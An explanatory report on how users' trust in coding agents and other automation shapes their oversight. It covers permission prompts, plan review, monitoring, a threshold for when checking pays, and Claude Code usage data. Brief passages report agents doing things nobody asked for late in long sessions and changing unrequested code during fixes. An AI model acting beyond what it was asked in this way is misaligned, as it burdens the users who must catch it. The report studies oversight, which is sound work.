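# Calibrated and uncalibrated trust in AI systems, and how trust affects the use of oversight

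## What calibrated trust is and which oversight steps depend on it

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on its own by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Suppose a developer has asked one to find out why the tests for a web shop keep failing. The agent asks for permission to run a command that will delete a folder of temporary files and rebuild the test database. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or first check what the folder contains. She has seen the agent run about forty commands that week without trouble, and she is halfway through an email, so she approves the command without checking the folder.

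Her decision depends partly on trust. Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability. Since the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have studied how well people calibrate their trust, first with autopilots and industrial control rooms. AI agents have made calibration an everyday problem, because a user can check an agent's work at several points but seldom has time to check at all of them.

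### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. An agent here is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. A developer who knows exactly what a command will do doesn't need trust to approve it, and trust matters little when the command runs on a throwaway copy, because a mistake there would do little harm.

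A user relies on a system when she lets it act or accepts what it produced. Lee and See used a model from social psychology to connect reliance to trust. In this model, beliefs about a system give rise to an attitude towards it, the attitude gives rise to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because she has no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners supervise agents, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who described having three hours to deliver and reading none of the code the agent wrote. This heavy reliance is weak evidence of trust, because the deadline could explain it.

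The same researchers surveyed practitioners about what makes them more willing to grant an agent permission. Of the 107 who answered, 57.0% chose trust in the tool or its vendor, while 82.2% chose a controlled or isolated environment and 81.3% chose a clearly bounded scope. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the shares do not show which reason matters most.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, mention a different distinction between trust and reliance, in which people rely on objects but trust only what could betray them. Lee and See's distinction is more useful for studying supervision because it doesn't assume that a user who clicked "approve" trusted the agent, when the user may have been in a hurry.

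### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See defined calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust. They called trust that falls short of them distrust, though many later writers prefer "undertrust."

A numerical example shows why calibration on average is not enough. An agent succeeds at 99% of file edits and at 80% of database migrations, which change how a database organises its data. Nine tasks in ten are edits, so its overall success rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80%, or 97.1%. Because its user has noticed that things rarely go wrong, she expects 97% success on both kinds of task. Over a thousand tasks, her expectations compare with the actual results as follows.

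| | File edits | Migrations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures she expects | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Actual failures | 9 | 20 | 29 |

Her estimate of the total number of failures is off by only one, but she overtrusts the agent by 17 percentage points on migrations and undertrusts it by two points on edits. These errors matter when she chooses which tasks to check. Suppose she has time to check a hundred of the thousand tasks, and a check always reveals a failure if there is one. Because she expects the same success rate on both kinds of task, she has no reason to favour either, so she checks about 90 edits and 10 migrations and finds roughly three failures. If she had used all hundred checks on migrations, she would have found twenty.

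Her trust lacks resolution, which Lee and See describe as how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. The agent's success rate differs by 19 points between the two kinds of task, but she trusts it equally on both. Specificity, a related idea that is easily confused with resolution, concerns whether trust attaches to the whole system or one of its functions (functional specificity), and to its long-run record or its current state (temporal specificity). A user who expects 98% success on edits and 96% on migrations has functionally specific trust, since she judges the two separately, but the resolution of her trust is still poor.

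Temporal specificity matters when an agent runs for a long time. One developer interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) had noticed that after thirty minutes to an hour an agent accumulates too much context and begins to do things nobody asked for. If that is right, trust should fall as the session goes on, and a user who is still as confident in the second hour is overtrusting an agent she judged correctly at the start. Specificity is probably harder to achieve with a coding agent than with an autopilot, because an autopilot has a fixed set of named modes, whereas a coding agent can move from an edit to a migration within a single request.

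### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for what poorly calibrated trust leads people to do. Misuse is overreliance on automation, not malicious use, which is what the word usually means in writing on AI safety. It can take the form of automation complacency, where people monitor a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, or automation bias, where they follow its advice, or take the lack of a warning to mean nothing is wrong, instead of weighing other evidence. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause.

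Lee and See wrote that overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of having them. In the worked example, misuse would be letting a migration run without reading it because the agent "is right 97% of the time". Underestimating the agent's accuracy on edits by two points is unlikely to make anyone give it up, but a larger underestimate could lead the user to reread 900 edits to find nine mistakes, or to make all the edits by hand.

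In Lee and See's formula, overtrust only "may" lead to misuse, because people's reliance on a system also depends on deadlines and habits. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers or managers automate a task without due regard for what is left to the human operator. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user who approves everything may be responding to a badly designed job rather than overtrusting the system.

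Lee and See also conceded that reliance is often a matter of degree. This is especially true with agents. A developer can hand over a whole task with or without keeping a veto over the plan, individual commands or the final result.

### The steps at which a user can check an agent

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the supervision of machines such as autopilots and industrial robots as a loop of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects, and revised the loop to seven stages, including waiting, which Sheridan's loop lacks. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025 and grouped their findings by when oversight happens: limits set beforehand, joint planning, monitoring during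 the work and review after it. Adding the permission prompt gives five oversight steps.

Setting limits in advance requires foresight. The user decides which files the agent may not touch or which commands it may not run, and writes standing instructions for it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its coding agent, Claude Code, has deny rules that block an action whatever else the user has allowed. The advantage of such a rule over the other steps is that it needs no attention once it is in place. But someone has to think of it first, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers guard against the failures they can imagine or have already experienced. Some spent a lot of time on configuration, while others kept the default settings and never looked further. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions and oversight, 50.5% said they constrain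 agents beforehand.

To review a plan, users need to understand the task and have a clear idea of what they want. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review each edit, or send it back. Mistakes are easy to correct at this stage because the agent has not written any code yet, but it is hard to notice what the plan leaves out. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often do not know how much detail an agent needs, and that agents miss requirements that would be obvious to a colleague, such as security or ease of maintenance, unless someone spells them out. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, although several of the developers treated a sound plan as good evidence of sound work.

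When a permission prompt appears, the user has to judge one action, usually within seconds and often in the middle of something else. To answer well, she has to understand the command, work out what it could damage and decide whether it belongs to the task she set. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee who did read them called the work exhausting. Users also pay less attention to the prompts as they see more of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Partly for this reason, new interactive Claude Code sessions now generally start in an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. The developer with the test database would normally have to switch to Manual mode to see her prompt.

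Watching the agent live requires sustained attention and enough understanding to recognise that the work is going wrong before it is finished. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their developers rarely monitored in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unless something prompted them. Yet 69.2% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. The two findings are compatible if people interrupt without having watched closely, and there are signs that they do. Only 26.2% of the survey's respondents said they watch which files the agent reads, and some of Dhanorkar's developers reacted to indirect cues such as an abnormally long run. Even when people interrupt, redirecting the agent may not work. One developer found that a redirected agent seldom gets back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite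 the request and begin again.

Developers who spoke with Dhanorkar and colleagues discussed reviewing an agent's code afterwards more than any other oversight step. Reviewers have to understand code they didn't write, which one developer compared to reading another person's handwriting. They also have to review the code again after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others. Developers took more care when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code bound for a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The volume of code also limits review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000, and few people can read that much carefully.

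These steps can partly substitute for one another. A developer who has restricted the agent to a single folder risks less by leaving a prompt unread, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers they studied skipped live monitoring because they had already split the work into small pieces that were easy to test later. A user who ignores one step may therefore be relying on another, or may have no other check in place.

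### How researchers measure trust and checking

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. Most studies ask participants to rate statements about a system or answer a single question about how far they trust it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews these instruments alongside behavioural and physiological measures, and criticises researchers for too often inventing their own questions without validating them. Some questionnaires also mix the attitude with the intention to act on it, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Behaviour is an imperfect measure too, because two people can accept the same advice with very different levels of trust. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) cite experiments in which participants' stated trust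 differed substantially from their behaviour.

Measuring calibration is harder still, because it requires comparing trust with the system's actual reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 studies that attempted it. The most common method was to check whether people rate the more reliable of two systems as more trustworthy. This shows that they can tell the systems apart, but a user who expects 99% success on edits and 97% on migrations would pass the test and still badly overtrust the agent on migrations. A better method is to work out how much reliance would be ideal and measure how far people deviate from it. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate images to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability, the experimenters could class someone who delegated 18 images as overtrusting and someone who delegated 10 as undertrusting.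 However, a participant may delegate simply to save effort, as Wischnewski and colleagues note.

Checking is easier to observe than trust. Software can record which changes and logs a user opened, and eye trackers can record where she looked and for how long. Neither shows that she understood what she saw. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

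Interruptions and approvals are easier to count at scale, but also easier to misread. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in a larger share of sessions than newcomers did, but also interrupted it more often per turn. Someone who counted only approvals would have concluded that supervision declined with experience. Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show that users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans. This suggests that people engage more with plans, though it could also mean that plans more often need changing. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since users who judged every command correctly would also approve 97% if the other 3% deserved refusal. To test whether users are reviewing carefully,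 an experimenter has to know which requests are bad, usually by planting them, and then measure the detection rate, which is the share of bad requests that reviewers catch.

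## When a user has good reason to skip a check

A developer who studied every command before approving it would let little harm through, but she might spend more time reading than the agent saved her. A user who seldom checks is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. Whether she checks too rarely depends on how the time a check takes compares with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The threshold for checking

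Take a single action that an agent proposes. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, c the cost of checking, and d the detection rate, here the chance that the user recognises a harmful action when she checks it. If she skips the check, her expected loss is pL. If she checks, she pays c every time, and some harm still gets through because she fails to recognise it, so her expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

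p × d × L > c.

Dividing both sides by dL gives the threshold p* = c/(dL). An action is worth checking if its chance of doing harm is above p*.

Suppose the developer with the test database needs 15 seconds to look inside the folder, and would need five hours, or 18,000 seconds, to repair the damage if the command deleted the wrong one. If her checks catch half of all harmful actions, p* is 15/(0.5 × 18,000), or 1 in 600. She should look if she thinks more than one such command in 600 would do that kind of damage.

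One half may be too high an estimate of the detection rate. Paid testers in an experiment by Anthropic caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the threshold rises to about 1 in 163. If an action has a 1 in 300 chance of doing harm, checking it is worthwhile for someone who catches half of all harmful actions but not for someone who catches 13.6%. People who are worse at reviewing therefore have less reason to review, and a manager who orders them to check everything may gain little from the time they spend.

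However, the detection rate depends on how someone checks. Suppose a user could catch 80% of harmful commands by spending a full minute on each. Checking would be worth her time if the chance of harm were above 1 in 240, a lower threshold than for someone who glances for 15 seconds and catches 13.6%. For a command with a 1 in 200 chance of harm, the glance takes 15 seconds and saves about 12 on average, while the careful check takes 60 seconds and saves 72. A user with good reason to stop glancing at such commands may therefore still have good reason to check them carefully.

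The threshold varies far more with the size of the loss. For a 15-second check it works out as follows.

| Detection rate | Five-minute repair | Five-hour repair | Loss equal to 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 163 | 1 in 16,000 |

A good backup can cut the time needed to repair an agent's mistake from five hours to five minutes, and then even a fairly unreliable agent needs no checking. This may be why so many of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues cited an isolated environment as a reason to grant an agent permission. But Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

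Each term is harder to estimate than the example suggests. The burden of a check, c, includes the effort of returning to the interrupted task and any trouble caused when reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions. The loss, L, may also fall on someone else. A developer whose mistake would mainly hurt her employer's customers may weigh only her own share of L and skip checks the customers would want.

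### How much a clean record proves

The user also needs a value for p. Nobody can tell her exactly what it is, so she relies on her trust in the agent, which is based partly on what it has done before. The developer has seen about forty commands run without trouble.

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged them to remember a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n when n is above 30.

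If each action does harm with probability p, the chance that n actions in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule's upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Forty harmless commands therefore put the limit at 3/40, or about 1 in 13. An agent that did serious damage once in every 50 commands would still have a 45% chance of getting through forty without incident. To bring the limit down to 1 in 600, the developer would need about 1,800 harmless commands, or 45 weeks at forty a week.

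People often rely on much less evidence. In *Decision Making in Avalanche Terrain*, Urs Gruber (2004) considers a slope where a skier has a 1 in 20 chance of setting off an avalanche. That is far above the risk that safety rules accept, yet on average people can ski the slope 19 times before anything happens. Those who see others come down safely may lose trust in the rules, and the skiers never learn how close they came to an avalanche. A team of British track workers had even less evidence before a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015. According to an accident report quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they had already walked back from the site once with trains running. Nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

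This doesn't mean that a user has to check her first 1,800 commands, because 3/n is a cautious upper limit on p and the threshold calculation needs a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in a decision calculation out of caution may backfire, and that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice. In this case, a user who starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely will estimate p at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless actions, which reaches 1 in 600 after 598 actions. If she starts with the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, her estimate will be 0.5/(n + 1), which reaches 1 in 600 after 299.

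The paper advises using all the available information. If good tests had shown that similar agents do serious harm in about 1 in 1,000 commands, a user with a threshold of 1 in 600 could reasonably skip the check on her first day. She would be relying on the tests, since she would have no record of her own.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these limits also compounds their pessimism. Suppose a job uses ten different commands once each, and each command has run 180 times without harm. The limit for each command is 1 in 60, and adding the ten limits together suggests that as many as one job in six could go wrong. But 180 harmless runs of all ten commands amount to 180 harmless jobs, so the limit for the whole job is also about 1 in 60.

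### Why an agent's record proves less than a surgeon's

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists three conditions for the rule of three: independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. The rule also requires someone to notice every failure. An agent that keeps receiving new tasks can break all of these conditions.

The probability of harm changes with the kind of work. If nine in ten of the agent's actions are file edits and the rest are database migrations, a record of 1,800 harmless actions contains only about 180 migrations, so the limit for migrations is 1 in 60. The record gives no limit for kinds of tasks the agent has never attempted. The agent can change too. The vendor may well replace the underlying model during the 45 weeks the developer needs to collect her 1,800 commands, and she would then have to decide how much of the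 old record still counts.

An agent's actions are also not independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start of a session may issue thirty commands based on the same mistake. If the 1,800 commands came from 60 sessions of thirty, and each session succeeded or failed as a whole, the user has seen only 60 trials. She can conclude at most that fewer than about one session in 20 goes wrong.

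Harm also varies in size, and the larger the loss, the rarer it must be before a user can reasonably skip a check. A user whose checks catch half of all harmful actions needs 1,800 actions with no harm found to conclude that errors requiring a five-hour repair are rare enough. For a loss equal to 500 hours, she needs 180,000.

Unnoticed failures are probably the most serious problem. A command can expose a password or damage a backup without anyone finding out for months. If the user notices only a tenth of the failures, 1,800 actions with no noticed failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 60, and she would need 18,000 such actions to lower it to 1 in 600. Surgeons can miss complications too, but their patients may come back with symptoms, whereas an unused backup may show no sign of damage.

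### How skipping checks keeps overtrust in place

Whether a user notices failures depends partly on whether she looks for them. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, the harm stays hidden unless a check reveals it, and checking a harmful action reveals the harm half the time. If she checks all of 1,000 actions, she will find about five failures and has less than a 1% chance of finding none. If she trusts the agent and checks only a random tenth of them, she has a 61% chance of finding none, even though about ten of the 1,000 were harmful.

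Her record then shows no harmful actions. If she applies the rule of three to all thousand actions, she will conclude that the agent does harm less than once in 333 actions, when the true rate is more than three times as high. Her mistake is to count unchecked actions as harmless. She has made a hundred checks, each with an even chance of revealing a harmful action. These are equivalent to about fifty fully reliable checks, so she can conclude only that the rate is below 6%.

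Overtrust reinforces itself. A user who trusts the agent too much checks less, so she finds fewer failures, which seems to confirm that she was right to trust it.

The loop is especially strong when nobody tells users about the failures they miss. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) describes a flight simulation in which participants watched four engine gauges while also steering and managing fuel. Automation normally corrected any abnormal reading. When it failed to, participants had ten seconds to step in. After that, the gauge reset itself, and no message told them they had missed anything.

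Looking at the gauges was also less rewarding when the automation was more reliable. Of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, the more reliable version corrected 14 and left two for the participant to find, while the less reliable version left seven. Bagheri and Jamieson cite an older argument by Jerison and Wing that finding a signal is what encourages people to keep looking. If that is right, a user of a reliable agent gets little encouragement to check, even when she checks well.

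A failure that users can't miss should break the loop, but perhaps only briefly. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, put 20 students in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When that car braked too hard for the system to handle, an alert told the driver to brake. Before the alert was available, drivers took 1.62 seconds to respond in the last of three practice trials. After seven trials with correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. Then the experimenters left out an alert, and the average response slowed to 2.63 seconds.

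Half of the students then had a second missing alert in the next trial. They braked after 1.73 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds the first time, so they had started watching the road again. Before the failure, 15 of 27 recorded comments showed drivers using the alerts to judge the situation, compared with 6 of 28 afterwards. Yet their ratings of the alerts recovered quickly once correct alerts resumed, and Inagaki and colleagues concluded that designers should not count on a missed alert to keep drivers vigilant. The recovery was not necessarily a mistake, since the alerts worked in all the remaining trials. But the students had seen the failure happen, while a user whose agent quietly damages a backup has not.

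Because of this loop, a check can be worth more than the threshold formula implies. Besides preventing harm, it tests the user's estimate of p. The agent in the earlier example does harm once in a hundred actions. If each failure eventually takes up five hours of the user's time, a user who wrongly believes the rate is 1 in 1,000 will skip every 15-second check. She then loses a net 75 seconds on average per skipped check, or about 21 hours over a thousand actions. Checking 200 actions at random would take 50 minutes and have a 63% chance of exposing at least one failure. She therefore has reason to make some checks even though, by her own estimate of p, no single check is worth the time.

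### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

Users who skip checks for good reasons will still miss some failures. Suppose an agent does harm in one action in 1,000, and its user, for whom checking is worthwhile only if that rate is above 1 in 600, approves 2,000 actions without checking. On average, two of them go wrong and she loses ten hours. Checking all 2,000 would have taken eight hours and twenty minutes and prevented one of the two failures, so she would have lost more than thirteen hours in total. She was right to skip the checks, although someone investigating the two failures would find that she had approved both actions without reading them.

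Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000 about people who monitor automated equipment. An operator with several displays cannot watch them all at once, and has little reason to look often at one that seldom shows a fault. Even an ideal monitor will therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when reliable equipment fails. Researchers need to work out how often an ideal monitor would look before they can call an operator complacent. Moray later distinguished "complacent" monitors, who look too rarely, from "sceptical" ones, who look more often than they need to, and "eutectic" ones, who look about as often as they should.

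In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, the two researchers also objected that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

The argument sets a demanding standard of proof, because the ideal division of attention depends on what one counts as a loss. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate that ideal for the flight simulation. They measured how performance on each of the three tasks fell as people looked at it less often, then searched for the division of attention that gave the best overall result. In their solution, an ideal monitor looks at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds when the automation is reliable and about every 4.4 seconds when it is not.

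This seems to contradict the idea that reliable equipment should be checked less often. The reason is that their model counts the share of failures a person misses, so missing one failure out of two is as bad as missing half of seven. Under the threshold rule, every failure counts equally, and checking the less reliable automation is worth three and a half times as much because there are three and a half times as many failures to find. Counting shares made sense in an experiment where participants had to treat all three tasks as equally important. The number of failures is a better measure for a developer, who has to fix each one.

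Participants with the reliable automation checked the gauges less often than was ideal by Bagheri and Jamieson's benchmark, but they came closer to the ideal over time. Complacency should grow with experience of a reliable system, so the researchers doubted that it explained the infrequent checks.

Someone who clearly checks too little may have a reason other than misplaced trust. According to Aerossurance's summary of her 2012 conference paper, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In this report's terms, a user may underestimate p, or may estimate it correctly but care less about L or more about c than others would like. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites an argument by Wickens and Dixon that operators often know a diagnostic aid is unreliable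 but still depend on it when they are busy, to save mental effort for other tasks. More accurate information about the agent's reliability would help a user who underestimates p, but it would not give a busy user more time.

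## How trust grows with use and how it changes supervision

A user's trust in an agent changes as she works with it. Some of the earliest experiments to track these changes closely used a simulated milk plant, where operators could run the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller.

### Faulty pumps in a simulated milk plant

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with the pasteurisation plant. Raw milk collects in a vat, and pumps send it through a heater. Milk that comes out between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. Operators controlled the steam by hand and could either type in a flow rate for the pumps or switch them to automatic. They had to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat, and they rated their trust in the pumps as they worked. For *A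 Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the work with twelve students, more than in the original.

A pump could have a control fault, where it delivered a different flow from the one the operator had requested, or a display fault, where the screen showed a different flow from the one the pump delivered. Either fault could be constant or variable. In the rebuilt plant, a constant control fault added 10% to the flow, while a variable one made it vary randomly around the requested rate, typically by about 2%.

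Any sign of incompetence lowered the operators' trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. An operator who knows that the pumps always deliver too much can ask for less, but she can't correct for an error she can't predict. A coding agent's mistakes are probably more like the unpredictable fault, because the same request can succeed one day and fail the next.

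Operators who lost trust in one function of a pump also trusted its other functions less, but their distrust didn't spread to an independent component of the plant. It is hard to say what counts as an independent component in a coding agent, because the same model edits files and runs database migrations. A user who sees a migration fail may well become more suspicious of the edits, and she would have some reason to if both depend on how well the model understood her instructions.

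With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience in the original experiments. In Jieun Lee's replication, average trust in pumps without a control fault rose only slightly over four runs, from 77.5 to 81.7 out of 100. The first rating was already high, perhaps because the participants had completed at least eight training sessions.

Muir and Moray found a strong link between trust and behaviour. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't, and they monitored it less when they trusted it more. But groups can differ greatly in how much they rely on automation in nearly the same plant. Jieun Lee's student participants kept the pumps on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original study. Lee suggests this may be partly because people have become more familiar with automation since the 1980s, and partly because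 the pumps were hard to run by hand, which may have undermined the students' confidence in themselves.

### How slowly trust recovers

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a similar pasteurisation plant, which had three automatic controllers. Both the brief and the lasting faults introduced in the experiments affected trust over several trials. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, also published papers on the research together.

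According to Lee and See, a simple equation captures this delay. In each trial, trust closes part of the gap between its present level and the level that the automation's current performance would eventually produce:

new trust = T + k(R − T).

Here T is the operator's current trust, R is the level where trust would settle if performance stayed the same, and k is the share of the gap between them that closes in one trial. Suppose R is 90 when the plant works and 50 when it is faulty, and k is 0.3. During a three-trial fault, trust falls from 90 to 78, 70 and then 64. After the repair, it climbs to 72, 77, 81 and 84 over the next four trials.

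If 90 and 50 are the right levels of trust in the plant, the operator overtrusts it while the fault lasts and undertrusts it after the repair. A larger k would shorten both periods, but it would also make her trust drop sharply after every random failure. If an agent fails at random once in a hundred tasks, a user whose trust collapsed after each failure would be wrong about the next task almost every time. Slow adjustment works well when a system's reliability seldom changes, but poorly when the vendor replaces the model or the agent loses track of its instructions late in a session.

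Trust did not fully recover after the faults in the actual experiments. Lee and See suggest that this may be because operators who had switched to manual control couldn't see how the automatic controller would have performed. In the equation, trust stops changing when no new evidence arrives. A developer who goes back to approving each command still sees what the agent proposes, so she can regain trust without letting it act. But if she goes back to writing the code herself, she stops getting evidence about the agent.

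When a fault was permanent, operators' trust fell until they understood the fault and learned to work around it. Their trust could then rise again even though nobody had repaired the controller. This renewed trust may have been reasonable, because a machine with a known fault can be safer to use than one with an unknown fault.

The order of good and bad experiences also affects trust. Lee and See cite research in which people trusted and used automation less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improved. A user whose first week with an agent goes badly may therefore undertrust later versions of it, especially if she seldom tries them.

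### Trust compared with self-confidence

Operators in John Lee's experiments also rated how confident they were in running the plant by hand. They tended to use automatic control when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, and manual control when the reverse was true. A statistical model that combined trust and self-confidence over time with each operator's bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Another experiment with different faults confirmed the result and found that operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

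In simplified form, an operator chooses automatic control when

T + b > S,

where T is her trust, S is her self-confidence and b is her personal leaning towards automation, which may be negative. Take two operators with no such leaning who both put their trust at 70. If one rates her own ability at 80 and the other at 50, the first will work by hand and the second will use the controller.

In a study that Lee and See cite, drivers made the same comparison between their own ability and the machine's. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers lost more trust in it and relied on it less if they were in a city they knew, where they were more confident of finding their own way. But people can misjudge their own ability as well as the machine's. In another experiment, the experimenters modelled the automation on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, yet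 the participants had more confidence in themselves.

The comparison is better at explaining who does the work than who checks it. A developer who has never written a database migration has good reason to give the job to an agent, but her inexperience also makes her unlikely to notice its mistakes. Her low self-confidence lowers the detection rate in the previous section's threshold, so she may delegate the migration and gain little from checking it. An experienced database engineer may prefer to write the migration herself, though she would be the better reviewer.

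Small differences in trust between people can also grow. Lee and See describe how one operator might trust a controller just enough to switch it on, see it work well and come to trust it more. Another, who starts with slightly less trust, might stay with manual control and never find out that the controller works. Operators can therefore end up using only one mode. In Jieun Lee's replication, three of the nine participants whose results were analysed ran the pumps entirely by hand, and three used only the automatic mode. These six kept to the same mode even though the faults changed from session to session.

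Monitoring automation after handing over the work is the closest equivalent to overseeing an agent. In John Lee's last experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, as Muir and Moray had also found. This is sensible if their trust matches the machine's reliability, but Lee and See note that it can also feed the self-reinforcing loop described earlier.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

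The usage study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026 was much larger. It measured what users did but did not include a survey of how much they trusted the agent. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

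Interruptions became more common too. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic concluded that users change their strategy with experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This supervision by exception can be sensible, but experienced users may instead be checking less than they should and interrupting more only because more goes wrong.

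The reasons for interrupting give some support to Anthropic's view. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context, which generally requires knowing something about what it is doing. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can notice some of these problems without reading the agent's work, so these interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or supply missing context in only about 3% of turns.

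The rise in interruptions also doesn't show that anyone became more watchful. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approve, and that these rates never change with experience. If auto-approve goes from 20% to 40% of sessions of equal length, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% solely because more sessions use auto-approve. Refusing an action at a permission prompt is also an intervention, so an interruption may replace a refusal the user would have made before.

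Longer turns could have a similar effect. If a newcomer's turns last 45 seconds and she interrupts 5% of them, she interrupts once in every 15 minutes of the agent's work. If an experienced user's turns last 90 seconds and she interrupts 9% of them, she interrupts about once in every 17 minutes. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns, but slightly less often for the same amount of work. Anthropic does not report turn length by experience, though it notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

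The most experienced users in the comparison were also unusually frequent users. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Some people who found the agent unreliable had presumably stopped using it long before then. Part of the gradual rise in auto-approve, which Anthropic interpreted as a "steady accumulation of trust", may therefore have come from distrustful users leaving.

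Other figures come from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. These figures are for tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or running code. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. At first sight, users seem to supervise complex tasks less, even though mistakes are more likely there.

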